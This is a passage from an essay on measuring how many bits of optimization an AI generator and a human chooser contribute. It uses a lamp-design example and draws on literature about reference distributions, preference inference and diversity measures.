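With the two-option menu, the generator's search raises the probability of getting the best lamp from 1 in 2^20 to one half, which is 19 doublings, or 19 bits. The customer's pick then raises it from one half to 1, which adds one bit, for a total of 20 bits.

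The 1 bit for the pick can't be added to a tail rank. The best lamp on the generator's menu has a tail rank of 20 bits, and adding 1 gives 21, more than it takes to single out one design from the whole space. Adding 1 to the coin toss's average of 10.5 gives 11.5, which is far too few. The average tail ranks do add up (10.5 + 9.5 = 20), but then the customer's share of 9.5 bits is not a ratio of probabilities, and the log2 k limit doesn't apply to it.

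The target has to stay the same throughout because different targets give different figures, even for the same two lamps and the same pick:

| Target | Blind draw (P0) | Blind pick from menu (P1) | Customer's pick (P2) | Search bits | Selection bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp in the best half | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A lamp in the best quarter | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A lamp in the best 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1/2 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
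| The best lamp | 1/1,048,576 | 1/2 | 1 | 19 | 1 |

We also have to measure the second step from the probability that the first one reached. Suppose the target is a lamp in the best quarter, and we measure the customer's skill separately by letting him choose between two lamps drawn at random from the whole space. His chance of getting a lamp in the best quarter rises from 1/4 to 7/16, which is 0.81 bits. Adding this to the generator's 1 bit gives 1.81 bits, but the generator and customer together achieve 2 bits.

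The original lamp example, with 16 search bits and 2 selection bits, passes the test when the target is the lamp the customer would like best among the 16 that meet his specification. A blind draw from all designs finds that lamp once in 2^20 attempts, and a blind pick from the menu finds it once in 16, so the search contributes 16 bits. The customer gets it one time in four, because the menu shows four of the 16 and he always picks it if he sees it, so his selection adds 2 bits. If the target is any lamp that meets the specification, the same process gives 16 search bits and no selection bits, because every lamp on the menu already qualifies.

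## How do the AI's bits depend on what its search is compared with?

The lamp generator's search counted as 16 bits because we compared it with a blind draw from all 1,048,576 designs, but no manufacturer chooses designs that way. Suppose the manufacturer's previous generator found one of the 16 best designs a quarter of the time. The new generator always finds one, so its search counts as 2 bits compared with the previous generator and zero bits compared with its own usual output.

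The lamps and the customer's pick are the same in all three cases. The pick is worth up to 2 bits each time because it is compared with a blind pick from the menu. The AI's share of the credited bits is 89 per cent, 50 per cent or zero, depending only on the reference distribution for its search.

### One paragraph, four references

The figures vary much more for text. Suppose a shop asks a language model to explain in 500 characters how to change the lamp's bulb. To find the tail rank of the result, we need the probability of a paragraph that explains the job at least as well.

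The AI's search measures the most bits when it is compared with a machine that types at random. With 27 symbols (26 letters and a space), each character takes log2 27, or 4.755 bits, so 500 characters take about 2,380 bits. A paragraph of that length would reach this maximum only if no other paragraph were as good. A great many would be equally good, and we have to estimate how many.

Language models help with the estimate because they assign a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word). A token's surprisal is minus log2 of its probability, and the sum of the tokens' surprisals is the surprisal of the whole text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) finds an average of 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token, which is consistent with Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character. At that rate, 500 characters of ordinary English carry about 500 bits,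 and there are something like 2^500 ordinary English paragraphs of that length.

Most of those paragraphs have nothing to do with light bulbs. If one in a billion (about 2^30) explains the job at least as well as the model did, then 2^470 paragraphs are good enough, and the tail rank is 2,380 − 470 = 1,910 bits. The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, but changing it to one in a trillion would only raise the result to about 1,920 bits. About 1,880 of these bits are for writing English at all, so a paragraph about the weather would get them too.

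The estimate of 500 bits is also rough. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four fairly small models on several kinds of text. They found that the average surprisal per character falls as a model gets more preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, and is higher for poems than for web pages. A paragraph near the end of a long manual would therefore tend to carry fewer bits than the same paragraph with no text before it.

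We can also compare the model with itself writing without a prompt. If its unprompted text resembles ordinary English, it will explain the bulb equally well about one time in a billion, so the paragraph scores 30 bits. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use a similar reference. They calculate the surprisal of an exact text under the model without a prompt and then with the human's input, and credit the difference to the human.

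If the reference includes the prompt, the AI is credited with almost no bits. If the paragraph is of middling quality for this model, half of the model's prompted outputs are at least as good, which gives 1 bit. A single random draw averages 1.44 bits, so the model has done no better than chance. The same is true on average of any system compared with its own output, however capable it is. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, proposes a related measure, the proportional increase in the probability of rare but valid outcomes over a passive baseline. It is also zero when a system matches its baseline, and he notes that this doesn't mean the system lacks intelligence.

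The log2 k limit also uses the model's own prompted output as its reference. Someone who chooses among four of the model's paragraphs supplies at most 2 bits relative to that output, while the 1,910 bits for writing them are relative to random typing.

Even "the model's own output" can mean several things, depending on the version of the model. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers have trained further to follow instructions. It reports that the further training reduces the number of ways a text could plausibly continue at each step. The same paragraph can therefore be common in the output of one version and rare in that of another.

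The last comparison is with competent human writers given the same request. The paragraph scores 2 bits if a quarter of them would do at least as well, 0.15 bits if nine in ten would, and 10 bits if one in a thousand would.

| Compared with | Chance of a paragraph at least as good | Search bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 1 in 2^1,910 | 1,910 |
| The model without a prompt | 1 in 2^30 | 30 |
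| Competent human writers | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| The model with the prompt | 1 in 2 | 1 (a random draw averages 1.44) |

We could measure the AI's bits relative to human writers by commissioning paragraphs and having a judge rank them blind. But the number of writers limits how many bits we could detect. If none of a hundred writers matched the model, we could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 per cent of such writers would, which amounts to at least 5 bits. This method can't measure hundreds or thousands of bits, so figures that large have to be calculated from an assumed distribution.

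Comparing text with random characters is also a poor way to tell writers apart. On a 27-symbol alphabet, Chattopadhyay's figures are 0.74 bits per character for prose by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.77 for prose by humans.

### "The entire problem"

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but if the default treats all possible states of the world as equally likely, a taco scores the same in both places. We can fix this by giving tacos a lower default probability in the desert, but then we must already know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the measure.

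Another commenter worried that the bits depend on the observer's ignorance. Someone who understood an optimizer completely would never be surprised by what it did, so it would seem to stop being an optimizer.

The post's author replied with the example of a room-tidying robot. If he gives an untidy room only 1 chance in 2,048 of becoming tidy without the robot, and the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. His knowledge of the robot doesn't affect the score, because the default describes the room *without* the robot. Becoming surer that the room would have stayed untidy would raise the score. He added that anyone who dislikes imaginary alternatives can run a controlled experiment, recording what happens to a messy room with the robot, then setting up the same room again and recording what happens without it.

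This answers the worry about ignorance, and it gives a sensible rule for choosing the default, which is whatever happens when we remove the thing whose contribution we want to measure. It gives less support to the figure of 11 bits, because nobody has watched thousands of untidy rooms to see how many tidy themselves. An owner who put the chance of that at one in a million would credit the same robot with 20 bits, and one who thought it impossible would have to credit it with infinitely many.

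The experiment also counts against using random characters as the default for a language model. If a shop lost its language model, an employee would write the lamp's instructions, or the lamp would come without any.

### Bigger spaces and easier problems

Another comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows a problem with simply counting outcomes. If the list of outcomes includes "a zillion ways" to break the laws of physics, all ranked below the ordinary outcomes, then anything that obeys those laws looks like a very strong optimizer.

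The paragraph's score can be inflated in the same way. If the random typing machine is given 27 more symbols that no English writer uses, the score rises by 500 bits, one for each character, although the paragraph is unchanged. The commenter proposed using the probabilities of outcomes instead of counting them. Outcomes that would never have happened then have a probability of zero, so adding them doesn't change the score.

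But a larger space doesn't always raise the score. *Intelligent Design explained* (2006) quotes Thomas English, who has written on the theory of search, as saying that 916 random draws have a 99.99 per cent chance of finding something in the best 1 per cent of a space of any size. A lamp in the best 1 per cent has a tail rank of at least 6.6 bits whether lamps have twenty features or forty. A given lamp's score rises only if most of the added designs are worse than it.

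A reader named Toby put a different objection to Yudkowsky, using two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the output has to be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits. Yet the second task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can do.

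Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy to us because we see at once that a short program solves it. Someone who had to submit random strings to a checker, with no idea what it was checking for, would find that task harder than the song. He thinks people's sense of what is impressive is a more complicated idea, which we should build out of the simpler measure.

The reply is consistent, but it assumes that blind guessing is the right comparison. We could instead compare the output with what a computer produces when it runs a random program. If a 100-bit program prints ten million 0s, a computer fed random bits will run that program at least once in 2^100 attempts on average, so the string scores at most 100 bits. A good song would presumably need a much longer program. This comparison fits Toby's intuition about which task is harder better than blind guessing does.

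### Trials, time and compute

Exhaustive search can get the maximum score because tail rank ignores effort. In *How to measure optimisation power*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's measure, one participant replied that resource limits affect the score by changing the outcome. If someone is going to destroy an AI in a year unless it produces something, and its exhaustive search would take longer than that, it will achieve nothing and score zero. The score therefore belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an abstract algorithm, and the same exhaustive search can score differently after ten minutes and after ten years.

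That makes the measure well defined, but another participant gave an example that it doesn't resolve. In one task, an AI receives two numbers, x and z, and has to find a y such that x + y = z. In the other, it receives a logical formula and has to find values for its variables that make it true. Computer scientists call the second task satisfiability, or SAT, and know of no method that solves every case quickly. We can set up the tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either. Both then score the same number of bits, even though the first takes only one subtraction.

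We can deal with both objections by allowing the reference the same resources as the AI. The lamp generator examined all 1,048,576 designs. A blind sampler allowed the same number of draws would find at least one of the 16 best designs with a probability of about 0.9999999, and it could recognise it by checking each draw against the specification. Against that reference, the generator's 16 bits fall to practically zero. The generator did useful work, but it showed no skill in deciding where to look. A generator that found one of the 16 best designs after examining only 64 would score about 10 bits, because a blind sampler succeeds within 64 draws about once in a thousand attempts.

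For subtraction and SAT, the AI's search could be compared with a standard program given the same computing time. Solving a subtraction problem would then score zero bits, and solving a SAT problem that the standard program almost always fails on would score many.

People make a similar adjustment without noticing. Yudkowsky observed that when we judge a solution, we take our own ability for granted and count only the improbability of what "would take us some effort". A solution that seems obvious to us counts for little, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would find it extremely hard. He thought people said that AI had made no progress partly because they were comparing machines with what any person could do easily, and by that standard the machines seemed worse than stupid.

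Familiarity with a program has the same effect. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had to find good moves in every game. But someone already impressed by its programmers for writing a program that wins wouldn't be more impressed by them after each new victory.

### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, define the "active information" of a search as log2(q/p), where p is the chance that a blind query finds the target and q is the chance that the actual search does. We used the same log-ratio to calculate the search bits when we followed a single target through the whole process.

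In one of their examples, someone has eight tries at a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. The chance of opening it is 8 in 100,000, or 13.6 bits. If the person knows that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the chance rises to 8 in 3,125, or 8.6 bits. The active information is the difference, 5 bits, or one for each wheel. It would be the full 13.6 bits for a search certain to succeed, zero for a search no better than chance, and negative for a search given a misleading hint.

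In *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, a response to an earlier draft by Dembski and Marks, Tellgren (2007) remarked that they had taken logarithms of probabilities and renamed them "information". The name matters because it suggests that somebody must have supplied the information. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of an intelligent designer. He and Marks argue that when a search succeeds at a hard problem, the information comes from the programmer, who built knowledge of the problem into the search.

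Dembski had made a similar argument about evolution in a 2002 book, based on the "no free lunch" theorem that no search method does better than blind search when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the points in a space. He concluded that natural selection couldn't have produced complex organisms unless somebody had built the necessary information in beforehand.

In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the no-free-lunch theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled pack spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other. He showed that averaging over all possible assignments of fitness to DNA sequences amounts to giving each sequence a random fitness, unrelated to that of similar sequences. Changing a single letter of a healthy person's DNA would then be as bad as assembling a whole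 new genome at random. In the real world, such a change usually does little harm, so a process that makes small changes and keeps the good ones can work. Häggström wrote that uniform distributions have "no privileged status" as models of what nature produces.

He gave a more visual example in a book review, *How objective is objective Bayesianism*. If every possible image of a million by a million black or white pixels is equally likely, the image will almost certainly look plain grey. Even if three quarters of it is solid black, the uniform distribution still predicts that the last quarter will be grey, while anyone who has seen a picture would expect it to be black.

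The review also shows that "equally likely" depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose a doctor knows only that the probability of a patient having a disease is between 0.1 and 0.4, and chooses the value that comes closest to making all the categories equally likely. With two categories, ill and healthy, that value is 0.4. If the doctor splits the healthy category into susceptible and immune, the value falls to one third, even though the doctor has learned nothing new about the patient.

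Häggström was writing about Dembski's book, before the 2009 paper appeared. Dembski and Marks acknowledge that active information is relative to a baseline, as decibels are, and that "other baselines can be used". *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) develops the measure as a statistical test, which compares repeated runs of a search with what would happen under a stated null distribution. Häggström's criticism therefore doesn't invalidate the log-ratio, but it does undermine the inference that somebody must have put the bits in because there are many of them against a uniform baseline.

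The same caution applies to an AI's search. Dembski and Marks calculate that typing letters at their usual English frequencies, instead of equally often, reduces the information per character from 4.76 bits to 4.05. Over 500 characters, that saves about 355 bits and requires only a table of how common each letter is. Spelling, grammar and common phrases account for most of the rest of the 1,910 bits. A language model learns these regularities from human-written text, so a high score against random typing mostly reflects how regular English is.

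### Matching the reference to the question

Someone deciding whether to use an AI at all should compare it with what would happen without it. For the shop, that could be an employee's paragraph (2 bits, in the example above) or a lamp sold without instructions. The answer will vary between users, because the same AI-written paragraph is worth more to a shop where nobody writes well.

Someone deciding whether to replace an AI with a newer one should compare the two using the same prompt, computing time and number of attempts. The choice of reference matters less in this comparison. Against a blind draw, the old lamp generator scores 14 bits for reaching the 16 best designs and the new one scores 16 bits. The 2-bit difference would be the same against any other shared reference, because the reference probability cancels when we subtract. Percentages, however, change with the reference.

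To measure what a person adds by choosing, we should compare their choice with a random pick from the same menu, keeping the AI and prompt the same. Because the AI is the same in both cases, it is credited with zero bits, and the person is credited with at most log2 k. But if the person also wrote the prompt, this comparison measures only part of their contribution. Without the prompt, the model would write a suitable paragraph only about once in a billion attempts, and the log2 k limit doesn't apply to a comparison that removes the prompt too.

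## Whose preferences should the count use?

The figures of 16 search bits and up to 2 selection bits depend on how we rank the lamps. Suppose, as before, that the generator searches 1,048,576 designs and finds the 16 that best satisfy the specification. It shows the customer four of them, and he takes one home.

If we rank lamps by the specification, the AI supplies 16 bits and the customer supplies none, because the four lamps on the menu meet the specification equally well.

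Now suppose the specification covered only brightness and cost, and the customer cares only about looks. If looks are unrelated to brightness and cost, the generator's 16 lamps are no more attractive to him than 16 designs drawn at random. A lamp picked at random from the menu has a one in four chance of being in his favourite quarter of all designs, the same as any random design. Measured by his taste, the AI's search contributes 0 bits and his own pick contributes up to 2.

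We could also combine the two by ranking every lamp that meets the specification above every lamp that doesn't, then ranking those that meet it by looks. The AI then supplies 16 bits and the customer up to 2.

| Ordering | Search bits | Selection bits | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| Customer's taste only, unrelated to the specification | 0 | up to 2 | 0% |
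| Specification first, then taste | 16 | up to 2 | 89% or more |

The usual split of 16 and 2 therefore assumes that the customer prefers even the ugliest of the 16 lamps to a beautiful one that narrowly misses the specification. This is quite a strong assumption, since most customers would presumably trade a little brightness for a much better-looking lamp. If the customer instead put looks first and never found two lamps equally good-looking, the specification would never affect his choice, and the split would go back to 0 and 2.

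### When the AI's score partly matches the customer's taste

Suppose the AI's score for each design and the valuation the customer would give it both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across all designs, with a correlation of 0.5. The AI offers four lamps, each with a tail rank of 16 bits by the AI's score. We can use these figures to work out what the lamps are worth to the customer.

1. One design in 65,536 scores more than 4.17 standard deviations above the average, so each lamp on the menu has a score of about 4.17.
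2. With a correlation of 0.5, lamps with that score have an average valuation of 0.5 × 4.17 = 2.08 standard deviations. Only 1.85 per cent of all designs are worth that much to him, which gives a tail rank of 5.8 bits.
3. Lamps with the same score still differ in his eyes. Their valuations have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87.
4. The best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above its mean. His favourite of the four therefore has an average valuation of 2.08 + 0.87 × 1.03 = 2.98. About one design in 690 is that good, which gives 9.4 bits.

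These are the tail ranks of lamps with the average valuation. Averaging the tail ranks themselves gives 6.2 and 9.7 bits, so a 16-bit lamp is worth about 6 bits to the customer, and his pick raises this to about 10.

His pick seems to add more than log2 4 = 2 bits only because we are measuring tail ranks against the whole space of designs. If we instead use a single target, such as a lamp that ranks in the top 1 in 690 by his preferences, the AI's search supplies 6.7 bits and his pick supplies 1.7. The AI's share is still 80 per cent, even though its contribution falls from 16 bits to 6.7.

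The same calculation for other correlations gives:

| Correlation | Typical lamp on the menu | Customer's favourite of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

A median design has a tail rank of 1 bit, so if the correlation is zero, the search achieves nothing for him. If the correlation is negative, he would do better picking a design at random.

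Searching harder improves the lamp less by his valuation than by the AI's own score. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, doubling the search from 16 bits to 32 raises a typical lamp from 5.8 bits to only 10.1 by his valuation. Even this gain assumes that the relationship between score and valuation stays the same for extreme designs, which nobody could check by comparing ordinary lamps.

### Which ranking to choose

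Ranking the options by the specification is easiest, because the specification is already written down. This is the right ranking for judging how well the AI did what it was told. But it doesn't measure whether the customer got what he wanted, and he gets no credit for noticing anything the specification left out.

If we ask him to state his preferences, his answer may depend on how we ask. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews experiments on this, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. They chose the two bets about equally often. But when they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet put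 a higher price on the riskier one.

For these gamblers, picking the safer of two bets counts as 1 bit if the bets are ranked by their choices and 0 bits if they are ranked by their prices. Slovic gives another example with two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the two, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the one that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues think that choosing encourages people to go by the most important attribute, while setting prices or matching values encourages them to weigh one attribute against another. If so, a customer may follow "specification first, then taste" when choosing a lamp but not when pricing one.

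Economists tried several times to eliminate such reversals and failed, but two teams eventually succeeded in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Considered preferences, the ones the person choosing would have after learning more and thinking it over, seem a better standard. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* recommends theories of value based on roughly this kind of idealised preference as a promising approach to machine ethics. But we can't observe considered preferences, and reflection may help create them. In health research, at least, they may often differ little from stated preferences. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* found little evidence that reflection changed how people valued states of health, though a minority seemed to develop their preferences during the study.

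A third party's ranking is appropriate when the question is about that party's preferences. For example, a fire inspector might rank lamps by fire risk. If a customer's taste is unrelated to fire risk, the customer's choice of lamp adds no optimization on average by the inspector's ranking, however carefully the customer chooses.

Sometimes several people's preferences matter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the view that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences from the view that an AI serving several should satisfy their combined preferences. Tail rank requires an ordering of the options, and combining several people's rankings may not produce one. Suppose three members of a household rank three lamps A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking.

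If we want to know whether a person who picks from an AI's menu has much influence over the result, the natural choice is that person's own considered ranking, or the best available estimate of it. We should use the same ranking to measure both the AI's search and the person's pick, since otherwise the two figures measure progress towards different things.

### Reading preferences from the pick

If we assume that the customer prefers whatever he picks, every pick counts as the best possible one. Even if he chose by tossing coins, we would infer that he liked the resulting lamp best and credit him with 2 bits.

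The same trick works on things that don't choose. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° as having the goal of setting it to 20°. They conclude that we need some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.

*Measuring Optimization Power* raises the problem with a coin. If 30 flips produce a random-looking string, how do we know that no mind wanted exactly that string? Yudkowsky answers that a claim about what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, should shorten our description of what happens by more words than it takes to state the preferences.

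Suppose the customer picks one lamp from each of 100 menus of four. Listing his picks takes 2 bits each, or 200 bits in total. We notice that he takes the lamp with the warmest light nine times in ten and otherwise takes any of the other three at random. With this rule, each pick takes an average of 0.63 bits to record. If stating the rule takes 30 bits, the whole description comes to 93 bits. The rule starts to shorten the description at the 22nd pick. Saying "he wanted exactly the lamps he took" wouldn't shorten it, because we would still have to list the lamps. A single pick could hardly ever justify inferring a preference, because listing the pick takes only 2 bits.

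Even if a preference shortens the description, Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better explanation that doesn't involve optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. The same can be true of people. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose from four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason. A rule about position would shorten the record of their choices, but choosing among identical pairs surely supplies 0 bits of optimization.

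Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a deeper problem. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function, meaning what someone wants, and a planner, meaning the way he turns wants into actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function if we choose a suitable planner. Our customer's record could come from:

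- a man who wants exactly what he takes and picks perfectly (2 bits a pick);
- a man who wants the opposite and always picks his least favourite (0 bits);
- a man who doesn't care and follows a fixed habit (0 bits).

We can't identify people's preferences just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. They argue that trivial explanations like these are among the simplest, and that any sensible explanation has a mirror image, with the planner and reward function both reversed, that is about as simple. We therefore need an assumption that we can't get from the behaviour, such as that people usually try to pick lamps they like. This seems a safe assumption about lamp buyers, but Yudkowsky's test can support a ranking only after we have ruled out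 the reverse ranking on other grounds.

Later measures restrict which preferences we may infer. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a definition by Kosoy that accounts for the complexity of the utility function, but calculating it requires searching all utility functions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead judge a system by its effects on a chosen set of variables that leaves out its own actions. For the customer, these variables might be brightness and colour, but not "the lamp he took".

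One of their experiments shows why an inferred goal can still inflate the result. A simulated agent had to reach a target area on a grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target, the agent's score for pursuing it fell, because more behaviours would have succeeded. But the score stayed high when they inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour, because the agent went to the nearest squares in the target area and so looked as though it wanted only those. Similarly, a customer who chooses one lamp but would have been happy with any of a hundred may look as though they wanted that one in particular.

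The safest way to use a person's past picks is to infer a ranking from some of them and measure other picks against it. This works only if the person's preferences stay the same from one pick to the next.

### Ties, cycles and preferences formed on seeing the menu

Tail rank counts everything at least as good as the outcome, so ties reduce the number of bits. If the customer finds three of the four lamps acceptable and doesn't care which of the three he gets, choosing one of them supplies log2(4/3), or 0.42 bits. He shouldn't be credited with 2 bits just because he happened to take the one with the longer cable.

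Yet people who say they are indifferent may not choose at random. In a study that Slovic describes, participants adjusted pairs of options until they found both equally attractive. When they later had to choose from these pairs, they tended to take the option that was better on the more important attribute. A choice between two such options counts as 0 bits by their stated values, but as up to 1 bit by the preference they showed in choosing.

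Cycles are worse than ties because they leave no ranking, but they may be less common than people's inconsistencies suggest. In one experiment, real cycles caused only 10 per cent of preference reversals. The other 90 per cent came from people valuing a bet differently when they priced it than when they chose. If a customer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but prefers all three to D, we can treat the three as tied, and avoiding D is again worth 0.42 bits.

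The hardest case is a customer who has no ranking until he sees the options. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* contrasts the theory that people have stable preferences that their behaviour reveals with the theory that they construct preferences when asked. Slovic's review supports the theory of constructed preferences for complex or unfamiliar choices.

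In a thought experiment by Luce, a diner intends to order salmon, but he orders steak when he learns that the restaurant also serves frog legs. *Learning What to Want* explains that he infers something about the chef's skill from the frog legs. His change of mind is reasonable, but no fixed ranking of salmon and steak can describe it. If lamp menus work the same way, the generator affects the customer's ranking as well as the lamps he can choose from.

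This also undermines the log2 k limit, whose proof requires a target chosen before the options appear. Suppose one lamp on the menu has a hexagonal base, which the generator produces once in a thousand lamps, and the customer decides on the spot to rank lamps by whether they have one. By his new ranking, he has picked from the best thousandth of the generator's output, which counts as about 10 bits. But almost any lamp has some rare feature that he could have chosen instead.

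Wu tested for something close to this invention of preferences with 50 people, who read pairs of AI-written responses and picked the better one. In a fifth of the trials, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, labelled it as their choice, and asked for their reasons. They did not report the switch in 91 per cent of these trials. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other response, which called Lucifer a planet.

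Each of these people's choices supplied 1 bit under the ranking implied by their picks, but the choices of those who defended the wrong response supplied 0 bits under the ranking implied by their reasons. Failing to notice a switch doesn't prove that someone had no preference, though. The page showed only one response, so participants had to remember their pick to notice the switch, and some gave reasons that fitted their original pick even though they reported nothing wrong.

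Other evidence suggests that preferences can be more stable. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested whether choosing something makes people like it more. In an online experiment with 840 people, they paired each of several lotteries with another that was obviously better or worse, so that chance decided whether participants chose or rejected the original. Participants then chose between the original and a new lottery, with real money at stake. They took lotteries they had earlier chosen about as often as those they had earlier rejected. But lotteries state their prizes and odds exactly, while a page of text or a lamp design leaves much more room for interpretation. Experience may also make preferences more stable, since *Constructing Stable Preferences* describes how consumers' preferences often consolidate over time. A ranking a hotel buyer wrote down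 last month is probably a better basis for counting bits than one a first-time customer forms while looking at the options.

### Utilities instead of rankings

Tail rank ignores the size of an improvement, so it can assign more bits to an option the customer values less. Suppose three designs are equally likely by default, and the customer values them at 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle one for certain has an expected value of 3 and a tail rank of 0.58 bits. Tossing a coin between the best and the worst has an expected value of only 2, but its average tail rank is higher, at 0.79 bits.

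One remedy is to use utilities, numbers that represent the strength of his preferences, but their scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every utility or multiplying them all by 10 leaves every decision the same, so neither change should affect the amount of optimization.

*Optimisation Measures* adapts a measure that Alex Altair tentatively proposed. The adapted version divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the original expected utility. An improvement from 5 to 6 counts as 0.2. If we add 5 to every utility, the same improvement goes from 10 to 11 and counts as 0.1.

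John Wentworth showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to making outcomes easier to describe in a suitable code, which seems to give a measure in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* finds that each extra unit of utility counts as exactly one bit, so the measure depends on the scale used for utility. If the customer's pick raises his rating of the lamp from 6 to 8 out of 10, it counts as 2 bits, but on a 100-point scale the same change is from 60 to 80 and counts as 20. Measuring utility from the worst outcome removes this dependence on scale, but the result then depends on imaginary catastrophes, as we saw earlier.

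*Optimisation Measures* explains why a better formula is hard to find. It lists six formal requirements and one informal one. Formally, the measure should vary smoothly and stay the same when the zero or unit of the utility scale changes. It should be zero when expected utility is unchanged, rise whenever expected utility rises, and score a gamble as the average of its outcomes. Informally, it should be interesting and not behave strangely. The post proves that any measure with the six formal properties is expected utility, rescaled and shifted so that the default scores zero. It presents this as moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven requirements. Such a measure shows how much better off the customer is, but it doesn't count halvings of probability, so we can't compare it with log2 k. Scott Garrabrant's measure avoids this result by dropping the averaging requirement.

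In comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair argued that optimization needs only a ranking. An agent needs utilities when it has to choose between gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of a good result and a 60 per cent chance of a better one. On that view, a ranking is enough for someone who can see all four lamps and is certain to get the one he picks.

The 2024 measure by MacDermott and colleagues does use utilities and isn't affected by rescaling. It is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random. Someone who takes the better of two lamps four times in five scores 0.28 bits, and someone who always takes it scores 1 bit. For a single choice among k options, the maximum is log2 k, as before. Someone who always takes the *worse* lamp also scores 1 bit, because his choices are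 just as predictable, though MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such scores a minus sign. But the measure again leaves out the size of the improvement. With only two lamps, widening the gap between their utilities is just a change of unit, so the score is the same whether the better lamp is slightly or vastly better.

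## How many options are there when the proposals resemble one another?

Suppose the generator shows the customer eight lamps. Six are the same brass reading lamp with slightly different knobs, and the other two are a paper lantern and a clamp-on spotlight. With eight options, the log2 k limit is 3 bits, but a customer who doesn't care about knobs is choosing among three designs, one of which makes up most of the options.

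Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. A wood of 98 oaks, one ash and one elm contains three species, but it is much less varied than a wood with equal numbers of each. Ecologists therefore calculate an effective number of species, which is the number of equally common, wholly different species that would give the same diversity. We can calculate the effective number of options on a menu in the same way.

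### Hill numbers

Ecologists' usual formulas for this are the Hill numbers, which take their name from the ecologist Mark Hill. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, give the general form. If p is the share of the menu that an idea takes up, then:

effective number of order q = (sum over ideas of p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

A higher order q gives less weight to rare ideas. The shares on the lamp menu are 6/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which give:

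- **Order 0:** the number of ideas, 3.
- **Order 1** (the limit as q approaches 1): the exponential of the entropy. The entropy of the shares is 0.75 × 0.42 + 2 × 0.125 × 3 = 1.06 bits, and 2^1.06 is 2.1 effective options.
- **Order 2:** one divided by the sum of the squared shares. That sum, 0.594, is the chance that two random picks from the full menu show the same idea, and its inverse is 1.7.
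- **Infinite order:** one divided by the largest share, 1.3.

Picking from this menu can add more than 1.06 bits, so the logarithm of one of these numbers can't replace log2 k as the upper limit. A random pick would get the paper lantern one time in eight, so a customer who wants the lantern and always picks it gains 3 bits. A customer who wants a brass reading lamp gains only 0.42 bits, because a random pick would get one three times in four.

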